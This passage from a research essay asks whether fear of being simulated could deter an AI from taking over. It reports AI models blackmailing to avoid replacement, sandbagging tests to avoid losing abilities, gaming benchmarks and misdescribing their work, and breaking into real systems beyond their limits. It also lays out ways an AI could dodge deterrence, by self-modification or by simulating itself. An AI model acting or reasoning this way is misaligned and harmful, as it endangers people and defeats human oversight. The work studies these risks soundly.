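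Forethought is mainly interested in deals with AIs that might fail to take over, and its method works only while an AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. An AI that has already won no longer needs the $394. But if it suspected it was in a simulation, it would doubt again that it had won, and an AI with this utility function would lose practically nothing by giving up a planet in case it was being simulated. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that developers could train such an attitude, partly because a fairly rough version would be enough.

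### Whether results in a simulation count

The satiable AI in the table would receive real planets, but Nelson's original AI would only be allowed to continue inside the simulation. That reward matters to the AI only if results in a simulation serve its goal.

Digits computed in a simulation probably do count for Nelson's AI. In a 2010 discussion of his scheme on LessWrong, one participant pointed out that if a simulated AI works out 400 digits, a physical computer somewhere has really done so, but a simulated paperclip may not be a paperclip. Another participant imagined the reasoning of an AI that wants paperclips and doesn't count simulated ones. If its world is real, it can destroy humanity and make paperclips. If its world is a simulation, nothing it does will change the number of paperclips that exist. Only the possibility that its world is real gives it a reason to do anything, so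 it destroys humanity however likely a simulation is. In the decision rule, G and K are both zero for this AI.

Even a calculation might not count toward an AI's goal if it is done in a simulation. A third participant thought that "computing" a number must consist of something physical, such as storing the answer in a particular medium, and that the AI might care which medium. *Things that could go wrong* allows for goals that refer explicitly to things outside any simulation.

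Simulators can solve this problem by rewarding the AI in their own world, provided the AI cares about a world it has never observed. Whether it does depends on how its designers defined its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes calculating an AI's utility from its internal model of its environment, which it builds by acting and observing. Ten planets in the simulators' world would add nothing to the AI's utility if that model stops at the edge of the visible universe, but they could count in full if it includes the simulators and their world.

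*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers testing a proposed AI in a simulated environment, and finds a risk whether the AI's goal concerns the real environment or only the simulated one. The first kind of AI may realise it is in a simulation and manipulate the people running the test into serving its goal in the real world. The second has no interest in the real world for its own sake, but may still offer to do things for people there if they alter its simulated world to suit it. Simulators could therefore influence both AIs, by offering planets to the first and changes to its surroundings to the second. But being kind to the people in the simulation might be only one way for either AI to get what it wants, and both would also look for ways to get it without earning it.

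An AI that wants its reward signal as an end in itself has no reason to care whether the signal reaches it in base reality or in a simulation. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an idea of its grader, meaning whatever scores its behaviour, and does what it thinks the grader rewards. The model may want approval for itself, or as a way to protect another goal from modification. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog that works hard as long as obeying the trainer is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or there is spilled food nearby, its hunger makes it less obedient. A takeover would similarly tempt the AI, because afterwards it could set its own reward. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation would have to consider that a trainer might still be watching and could take that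 reward away.

Matolcsi expects AIs to be easiest to bargain with if they care only about their reward signal, their survival or some large but limited task. Such AIs gain little from one more planet but lose everything if simulators switch them off. However, an AI that values its survival above all has the same reason to resist its makers when they try to shut it down. Habdank tries to avoid this in Simulation Theology by having the AI value the continuation of the whole simulated run. The AI would then have no reason to resist when humans decide to shut it down, since the run would continue without it, but it would still have a reason not to provoke the simulator into ending the run.

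### Discounting the simulated case

An AI could give simulated results partial weight, rather than treating them as worthless or giving them full weight. In a numerical example from the 2010 discussion, an agent must comply with a demand or refuse it. The agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and gives each possibility a credence of one half. It knows that the simulation exists only to pressure the real agent into complying.

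| Choice | If the agent is real | If the agent is simulated | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Refuse | +50 | −100 | −25 |

Complying is worth 0 and refusing is worth −25, so complying is better. The participant who devised the example was trying to make sense of someone who would refuse anyway because they think only what happens outside the simulation really matters. One way to represent this attitude is to multiply the values of simulated outcomes by a discount d before adding them up. If d is 0.001, complying is worth −4.995 and refusing is worth 24.95, so the agent refuses.

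A discount that heavy isn't necessary. The agent complies only if

−5 + 5d > 25 − 50d

which means that d must be above 6/11, or about 0.55. An agent that cared slightly more than half as much about simulated outcomes as about real ones would still comply, and one that cared slightly less than half as much would not. The example is so sensitive because refusing is worth 60 more than complying to a real agent. If complying cost it only as much as a little lost sunlight, it could discount simulated outcomes very heavily and still comply.

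The person who wanted to refuse argued that a copy in a simulation wants the original to succeed, because the original's world is the one that matters, and knows that its own sacrifice helps. The copy would therefore rather suffer than see the original give in. This argument is consistent if the agent's goal concerns only the original's world. Another participant replied that Nelson's AI is different, because both it and its simulated counterpart just want the calculation completed, and either could complete it.

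### Refusing threats

Besides discounting, an agent might refuse because others have a reason to threaten it if they know it gives in to threats, so it may do better to adopt a policy of never giving in. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* includes an AI that regards simulation deterrence as coercion and, as a matter of policy, either ignores it or retaliates.

Someone in the 2010 discussion argued that an AI should adopt this policy before it first looks at the outside world, by modifying itself so that it can't understand threats from simulators. Anyone who then simulates the AI will find that it modified itself before they could threaten it, so the threat is useless.

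The reply was that the simulators might carry out their threat regardless. If the AI expects them to, it should modify itself only if

Pb × Pn > Pg

where

- Pb is the probability that it completes its calculation if it converts the Earth into computing hardware;
- Pg is the probability that it completes its calculation if it leaves the Earth alone;
- Pn is the probability that it is not in a simulation.

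An AI that has modified itself to ignore threats always takes the Earth. It succeeds with probability Pb if its world is real and fails if it isn't. An AI that hasn't modified itself spares the Earth and succeeds with probability Pg whether or not its world is real. The AI should therefore modify itself only if Pb multiplied by the probability that its world is real is greater than Pg. If Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.98, it must be at least about 99 per cent sure that it is not in a simulation.

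The inequality assumes that simulators always punish an AI that can no longer respond to them. If they do so only with probability e, the left side becomes Pb × (1 − e × (1 − Pn)). If they never do, the left side is Pb, and the AI should always modify itself. If the AI gives 10 per cent credence to being in a simulation, then with the same values of Pb and Pg, e must exceed about 10 per cent to deter it. That threshold is low, but the simulators would gain nothing from this AI by punishing it, so they would do so only if they cared about what other AIs expected them to do.

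A participant in a related thread noted that deterrence is certain to fail if every AI modifies itself to ignore all threats, even from agents it considers irrational, and every simulation meant to deter an AI counts as a threat. Either condition could easily be false. For example, an AI might ignore only the threats that people would withdraw if they knew it ignored them.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests another motive for such a modification. Someone who claims to control an infinitely large universe threatens to eradicate all the paperclips in it unless a paperclip maximiser hands over a few resources. A credence of 10⁻¹² in this threat may be enough to make the AI comply. To avoid being exploited by anyone willing to invent a large enough threat, the AI might change its utility function so that giving in no longer maximises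 it. The satiable AI in the earlier example would be even easier to exploit, because losing 1,000 planets hardly matters to it. It would be among the easiest AIs to deter, but it would also have one of the best reasons to stop listening to unseen beings, such as humanity's descendants, whose claims it can't check.

### Whether a reward escapes the problem

An AI that refuses to give in to threats can still accept offers. The usual distinction is that a threat leaves the AI worse off than if nobody had dealt with it at all, while an offer leaves it better off. Matolcsi's rule is that every being in the simulations should end up glad to have existed, partly for moral reasons and partly to keep AIs from classing his scheme as a threat.

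A reward offered alone has to be larger than one backed by a threat. If the agent in the 2010 example treats the threatened −100 as zero, refusing is worth 25 and complying is still worth 0, so the agent refuses. Simulators who relied on reward alone would have to raise it from 10 to more than 60. In the decision rule, an AI that refuses threats counts only the reward in G, not the punishment it would avoid by complying.

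It isn't always clear whether something is a threat or an offer. Nelson's simulators switch the AI off if it destroys humanity. The AI has then lost everything compared with being left to finish its calculation, but nothing compared with never having run, because the simulators created it and owed it no computing time. An AI with a rule against coercion would need another rule for choosing between these comparisons. Matolcsi thinks that an AI whose existence was constant misery might reasonably treat the creation of more AIs like itself as a threat, whatever anyone was offering.

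Some AIs would refuse rewards as well, however good the offer. *Things that could go wrong* considers an AI with an "anti-social" goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even if giving in would help with its other goals.

### Causal, evidential and updateless reasoning

An AI that is open to offers must still see a connection between its choice and the reward. An agent using causal decision theory chooses the action it expects to cause the best results. An agent using evidential decision theory chooses the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken, counting everything that the action is evidence for. An AI using either theory can be deterred while it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. If it is in one, sparing people will cause the simulators to reward it, so even an AI using causal decision theory has something to gain.

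The AI's decision theory matters more once the AI is convinced that its world is real. Casper describes a problem with the same structure as Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays the agent $10 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $1 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the dollar. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4.50 to the agent. Now paying would cost it a dollar and gain it nothing, so a causal reasoner keeps the money. A causal reasoner in base reality will likewise keep its planet once it knows that it isn't in the world where people would give it ten.

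An updateless agent pays the dollar because it does what an earlier self would have wanted to commit to, even after learning that the commitment has turned out badly. An AI of this kind could spare humanity even if it were certain that its world was real, as long as sparing humanity was a good policy in advance. An evidential reasoner normally keeps the dollar too, since it already knows how the coin landed. It might pay if it thought that heads had come up in another branch of reality and that it had a counterpart there, because its own payment would then be evidence that the counterpart had fared well.

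Soares and several others who discussed Matolcsi's post expected a powerful AI to reason in roughly the updateless way. Matolcsi answered that they were oddly confident about how the first AI to take over would reason. He thought it might well reason causally, as he believed many people do, so he still wanted to run many simulations. The commenter habryka argued that the way people respond to threats shows they don't reason causally.

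Casper thinks that an AI will learn its way of deciding from its training. In most reinforcement learning, the AI learns to value each situation by its future rewards, so it tends to drop a commitment once keeping it would no longer increase those rewards. Training that credited each choice with the total reward of the whole episode, including rewards from before the choice, would make the AI more updateless. Learning only from what actually happened pushes an AI towards evidential reasoning, and learning also from what would have happened otherwise pushes it towards causal reasoning. Casper also says that an AI needn't follow one theory in every situation. If he is right about common training methods, an AI trained with them would stop sparing people when it became sure that its world was real, unless it had bound itself beforehand to keep sparing them.

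Evidential reasoning can also make the number of simulations matter more than it should. Suppose that people succeed in one world in 100 and run ten simulations there, each containing an AI that gains one planet if it spares humanity. An AI in base reality loses one planet if it does the same. For every 100 worlds there are 10 simulated AIs and 99 real ones. A causal AI assigns a probability of 10/109 to gaining a planet by sparing humanity and 99/109 to losing one, so it destroys humanity. An evidential AI reasons that if it is in a simulation, the other nine simulated AIs will choose as it does, so sparing humanity will gain ten planets rather than one. Its expected gain is 100/109 of a planet, just above its expected loss of 99/109, so it spares humanity.

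The evidential AI has counted the ten simulations twice, once in its credence and once in the reward. Casper describes a similar case, in which a gambler who reasons this way accepts two bets that together lose $2 however the coins land. The AI also double counts only if it thinks that just one of the 100 possible worlds exists. If it thinks they all exist, its mercy is evidence that the 99 AIs in base reality are merciful too, so it weighs ten planets gained against 99 lost and destroys humanity.

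### An AI that simulates itself

*Things that could go wrong* lists an AI, probably an evidential reasoner, that chooses to run many simulations of itself. This would not help a causal reasoner escape deterrence, because nothing it does after the takeover can change whether it was in a simulation run by people when it started. An evidential reasoner would treat its intention to make copies as evidence that AIs like it probably make them too. It would conclude that it is probably one of their copies and so has less to fear from people.

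How much an AI can weaken deterrence by running copies of itself depends on its goal. Suppose there is one AI in base reality and one in a simulation run by people who reward mercy with ten planets, and that the real AI loses one planet if it spares humanity. A linear AI, which values each additional planet equally, gives each possibility a credence of one half and spares humanity, because its expected gain is ten times its expected loss. Now suppose it plans to run 98 copies of itself. Its credence in being the real AI falls to one in 100, but so does its credence in being the one that people would reward. The expected gain is still ten times the expected loss, because no real planets are at stake in the other 98 cases. The AI could change this only by rewarding its copies for destroying humanity.

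Copies are more useful to an AI that wants to survive. Under Matolcsi's terms, simulators give such an AI a 50 per cent chance of survival if it spares people and at most 25 per cent if it doesn't. With one real AI and one simulated one, sparing people raises its overall chance from 62.5 to 75 per cent. With 98 copies that it intends to keep alive whatever they do, sparing people raises its chance from 99.25 to 99.5 per cent. That gain is only a fiftieth as large, and a small risk that the survivors would build a rival could now outweigh it. Matolcsi considers this strategy and admits that he doesn't know how to reason about it. He expects that an AI which chose it would still leave people alive, because doing so takes so few resources.

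### AIs that never consider the question

All of this reasoning takes time and some interest in philosophy. An AI racing other AIs may have little time, and Nelson worried that an AI might destroy the world before the simulation hypothesis occurred to it. He later added in a note to *Things that could go wrong* that this could still be a partial win if the AI changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in.

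Other AIs might not have considered the question even with plenty of time. If AIs evolve through competition, acting as if the world is real might be so useful that they come to treat its reality as an axiom. Nelson called this irrational in the sense that AIs in this position would, on average, achieve more of what they want if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. But competition among AIs in base reality would never correct the mistake, because there are no simulators there to punish it.

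An AI might also understand the argument and dismiss it. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI wouldn't be capable of the complicated plotting needed to escape and seize the world, but adds that some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously. His guess seems wrong, since planning a takeover and speculating about what lies outside the universe are different skills. Habdank regards any tendency to ignore small probabilities of large losses as a vulnerability, which is one reason his worldview relies first on giving the AI a purpose and only then on deterring it.

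*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that it is certainly possible to build simulations that some AI agents can't distinguish from reality, for example agents that only trade on financial markets. Such an agent could know that simulations of it were running and still be unsure whether it was in one. The paper's question is whether, for a given task, an agent can be both advanced enough to do it and simple enough to be fooled by such a simulation. For deterrence, the task is taking over the world, and the agent must also be reflective enough to wonder whether it is in a simulation.

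Developers could encourage an AI to wonder whether it is in a simulation. Casper suggests telling it that its precursors were run in simulations before they were run in the real world, or teaching it why developers might test an AI this way. He expects the resulting belief to weaken as time passes and no simulator intervenes. Suppose an AI starts with a credence of one in ten that it is in a simulation, and thinks simulators would have an even chance of revealing themselves each year. After ten years without any intervention, its credence would be about one in 9,000.

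## How present models behave when they think they are being tested

Experiments on present language models can't show whether a belief in simulators would deter an AI from destroying humanity. The models suspect that a laboratory is testing them, not that their universe is simulated, and none has had the power to destroy humanity. The experiments can help answer the narrower question of whether an AI behaves better when it thinks somebody may be watching and could respond to what it does.

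Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers mostly look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They can miss it, because a model doesn't always write down what influences its choices.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. From the emails, Alex learns that the company is giving up that goal and will replace Alex later that day with a system that has the opposite one. It also learns that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers closed off milder options than blackmail, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to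 change Johnson's mind and that his superiors were out of reach.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. No model blackmailed him when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. In a version that Anthropic calls extremely contrived, most of the models it tested left Johnson to die in an emergency. Opus 4 did so in 65 per cent of runs.

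Anthropic then added a notice to Opus 4's instructions in the blackmail scenario, telling it to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going further. In 500 runs, Opus 4 stated that the situation was real 21.4 per cent of the time, and blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of those runs. It stated that it was in a test 64.8 per cent of the time, and blackmailed him in 6.5 per cent of those runs. In the remaining runs it did not commit to either view.

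These rates correspond to about 59 cases of blackmail in 107 "real" runs and 21 in 324 "test" runs, so chance can't explain the difference. But Anthropic warns that what a model writes about its situation may not be what it believes. The model's own verdict also determined which group each run fell into, so something else that varied between runs, such as how absorbed the model was in the story, could have affected both its verdict and its behavior.

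Comparing runs with the notice to runs without it avoids this problem. With the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in fewer than 30 per cent of runs, even if every run in which it gave no verdict is counted as blackmail. Without the notice, it blackmailed him in 86 per cent of runs when it faced only replacement and 96 per cent when its goal also conflicted with the company's. Raising the possibility of a test may therefore have restrained the model, as advocates of simulation deterrence would hope. However, the notice also made Opus 4 stop and think, which alone could have reduced blackmail.

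The runs in which Opus 4 called the situation real are less encouraging for deterrence. It had just considered whether it was in a test and could hardly have been certain that it wasn't, yet it blackmailed Johnson in more than half of them. A small suspicion might still protect humanity, because Alex had a lot to lose by behaving well, which means c in the decision rule was large. An AI that could spare humanity by giving up a few parts in 10 billion of its resources would need far less suspicion.

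### Changing the model's awareness

Researchers can get better evidence of cause and effect by altering a model's awareness that it is being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on an early study of this, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3 sometimes included remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment, that is, of whether the model behaves as its makers intend. In a follow-up post in March 2026, OpenAI reports that such remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved.

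The follow-up also examined where these remarks came from. The share of alignment tests that o3 recognised as tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a stage of training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests. A model can thus come to suspect that it is being tested without anyone teaching it to.

Anthropic's researchers look for a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to treating the situation as a test, then suppress that pattern while the model works. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of that model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities and safety tests), quotes the finding that this led to modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, mainly going along with harmful instructions and helping people misuse the model. Results on other tests changed little.

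*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, which reports that suppressing one pattern in a model, which distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation, made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misconduct. It behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 normally does, but still better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the model. But suppressing other patterns associated with test awareness also had little effect, and it is unclear why only one of them mattered.

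Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave well partly because it thinks it is being tested, and so behave somewhat worse in real use. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises people who are trying to misuse it, in which case it would ask the same question in real use and be equally careful. Under the second explanation, the model is careful because the request is suspicious, not because it thinks it is being observed.

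### Awareness in the models of 2026

Models have become more aware of tests since these experiments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's system cards. To produce these figures, an investigator examines a model's internal activity during a test, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's awareness of the test to something it did.

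OpenAI counts what a model writes in its chain of thought. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research and from a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's programming tool. The table shows the latest figures from both companies, but the different measures can't be compared.

| Model | What researchers measured | Share | Reported by |
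|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness affecting a choice, from internal activity | 32% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% | cheema |
| GPT-5.5 | Awareness in the chain of thought, Apollo's tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same level of reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
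| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Awareness in the chain of thought, simulated Codex tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% | OpenAI |

OpenAI has since found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

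A high figure doesn't show that awareness improves behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse when it recognises a test, or by how much. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't consider low rates like Astra's substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

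OpenAI tried to check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's good results in the Codex simulation, where it had 53 per cent fewer serious lapses than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer. The awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't mention might. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

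More realistic tests help only for a while, because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the strongest models more easily notice inconsistent replies from their tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. Partly for this reason, OpenAI supplements fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitors models during training and use, as its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains.

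### What the model thinks the test is for

A model that recognises a test still has to work out what the testers want. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They used a test in which a model doing office work meets an obstacle, such as a message denying it access to a file, and passes if it doesn't try to get round the obstacle. They compared six models' behaviour in this test with the same models' behaviour at similar moments in real use.

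All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Yet they mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Suspecting an observer didn't make these models more careful. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

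The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the rest. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it passed only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen stated that the model was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. Stating the test's purpose had large effects, raising the rate when the purpose was right and lowering it when it was wrong.

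This is the symmetry objection on a small scale. An AI that suspects it is being observed but misjudges what the observer wants may behave worse than one that suspects nothing. Laboratories publish what they want from their models and train them on it, yet the models still often guessed wrong. An AI trying to work out what simulators outside its universe want would have much less evidence.

One model did cheat less when told only that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very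 tentative because it took only a couple of days.

The finding may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" also gives a clue to what the testers are looking for. The improvement was also narrow. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated when the opportunity was an obvious trap, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task and misdescribed some of its solutions. peralice's impression is that outside such traps it cheats about as much as Opus 5.5. An AI that behaved well only when it recognised a trap would still be dangerous the rest of the time.

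### When a model thinks nothing is real

The belief that nothing is real can also remove a reason to be careful. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the model could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment.

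For most of each run, the models took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must belong to the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
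- An internal research model assumed at first that its targets were simulated. When it found evidence that one of them was real, it stopped of its own accord.

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a model showing less restraint because of a false belief. It stated the objection to its own plan, then dismissed it because it believed nothing was real. Its evidence for this was poor. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for its secure connections, though they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. Later signs of real victims didn't change its mind, because it took the people for scripted actors. Mythos 5 treated ordinary facts about the world as signs of fakery, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to easily tell reality from a laboratory's simulation.

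The incidents don't show that Claude wanted to harm anyone. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the instructions had encouraged the false belief. Anthropic also says Opus 4.7 persisted because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but the company's detailed account describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

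Anthropic began its search because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari reports that those models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation. That focus could have led them to break in whether or not they thought Hugging Face was real, so the breach is not evidence that believing they are in a simulation makes models less restrained.

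The UK's AI Security Institute looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, using simulated cybersecurity challenges with no connection to real systems. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it has worked out that nothing is real, the result is weak evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits.

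Astra was in a simulation under both sets of instructions, but it broke the limits about 30 times less often when the instructions stated them explicitly. Its suspicion that the setting was simulated therefore can't have been enough on its own to make it ignore the limits, unless the explicit instructions also made the setting more believable.

For an AI that cares about people, the possibility that its victims are real should work like simulation deterrence in reverse. Suppose it thinks that harming real people would be 100 times as bad as failing its task. If p is its credence that nobody real would suffer, it should hold back as long as

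100 × (1 − p) > 1

which means that it should go ahead only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that nobody real is involved. Anthropic's guidance for Claude makes the same point in words that cheema quotes: it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Mythos 5 didn't do this. It decided that it was in a simulation and then acted as though it were certain. Simulation deterrence needs an AI that takes a small chance of being wrong seriously, and at least in this run, a leading model did not.

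The effect of believing in a simulation may therefore depend on whether the AI is misaligned. An AI that cares nothing for people has no scruples for the belief to weaken, so fear of simulators could only restrain it or give it a reason to kill. A well-meaning AI might lose the restraint it already had. Developers who trained an AI through a series of simulations, to make it doubt that it was in the real world, would be encouraging the kind of mistake that Mythos 5 made. A belief in Bostrom's simulation needn't have this effect, because the people in it would exist and could suffer. But an AI might still reason as it does in a staged exercise, where no victims exist.

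### Consequences, habit or playing a part

When a model behaves better in a test, it may be trying to avoid a penalty, following a habit it learned in training, or playing the part of a well-behaved assistant under examination. Only the first is deterrence, because deterrence requires the model to be responding to what it expects the observer to do.

OpenAI's study of o3 contains some evidence that what a model expects its overseers to do can change its behaviour. In one test, the model learned that if it scored well, its developers would remove some of its abilities and not release it. It was also instructed not to use code. An early version of o3 first reasoned that nobody would know if it did, then that the testers could inspect the conversation, and concluded that it had "better abide". The final version deliberately did badly in 10.8 per cent of runs of the same test. This is misconduct,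 but it is still evidence of the effect, because OpenAI thinks that the model was at least partly trying to avoid losing abilities and not being released.

OpenAI also compared versions of the same test in which either a high score or a low score would block the model's release. During training, the model became more likely to reason about being in an evaluation only in the version where a high score would block its release, and where it therefore had something to gain by doing badly.

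Thinking about oversight doesn't reliably lead to good behaviour, however. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, the early version reasoned about grading or monitoring in 54.9 per cent of runs and misbehaved in 95.2 per cent. The released version reasoned about them in 2.7 per cent of runs and misbehaved in 0.7 per cent. It may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI is still trying to distinguish these explanations.

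Habit explains several of the other results at least as well. Training rewards a model for behaving well in artificial settings, so it could learn to be careful in such settings without thinking about any penalty. Fable 5.2's restraint around recognisable traps fits this explanation, as does the strong effect of naming a test's purpose in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. The notice in the blackmail experiment did not mention a punishment for failing a test, so Opus 4's low rate of blackmail there may also be a habit. Such a habit would give little protection once an AI had taken over the world, because its situation would look nothing like the tests in its training.

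Role-playing explains some of these results better than others. Opus 4 was far less willing to blackmail when it called the situation a test. If it had treated the story as harmless fiction, it should have been at least as willing to play the villain, though it may have been playing a well-behaved assistant instead. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models were given the role of attackers and mostly kept to it. An AI that plays whatever role its situation suggests, without weighing rewards, might spare humanity if it thought its mercy was being tested, but might not if it thought it was the conqueror in a story.

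A better test of deterrence would vary the penalty for failing while holding constant the model's belief that it is being tested. A deterred model would become more careful as the penalty grew, while a model acting out of habit would change little. Researchers could also vary how much the model gives up by behaving well, since the case for simulation deterrence depends on that sacrifice being tiny.

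Even if such an experiment showed that a model was deterred, the model would still need to suspect an observer at the right moment. Models seldom mention that possibility in ordinary use. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or monitoring in about 0.01 per cent of its staff's Codex conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns. Opus 4 apparently assumed that the blackmail scenario was real unless it was given a notice to consider that it might not be. Newer models need less prompting, at least in tests. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, recognised that it was being evaluated in about half of Apollo's runs.
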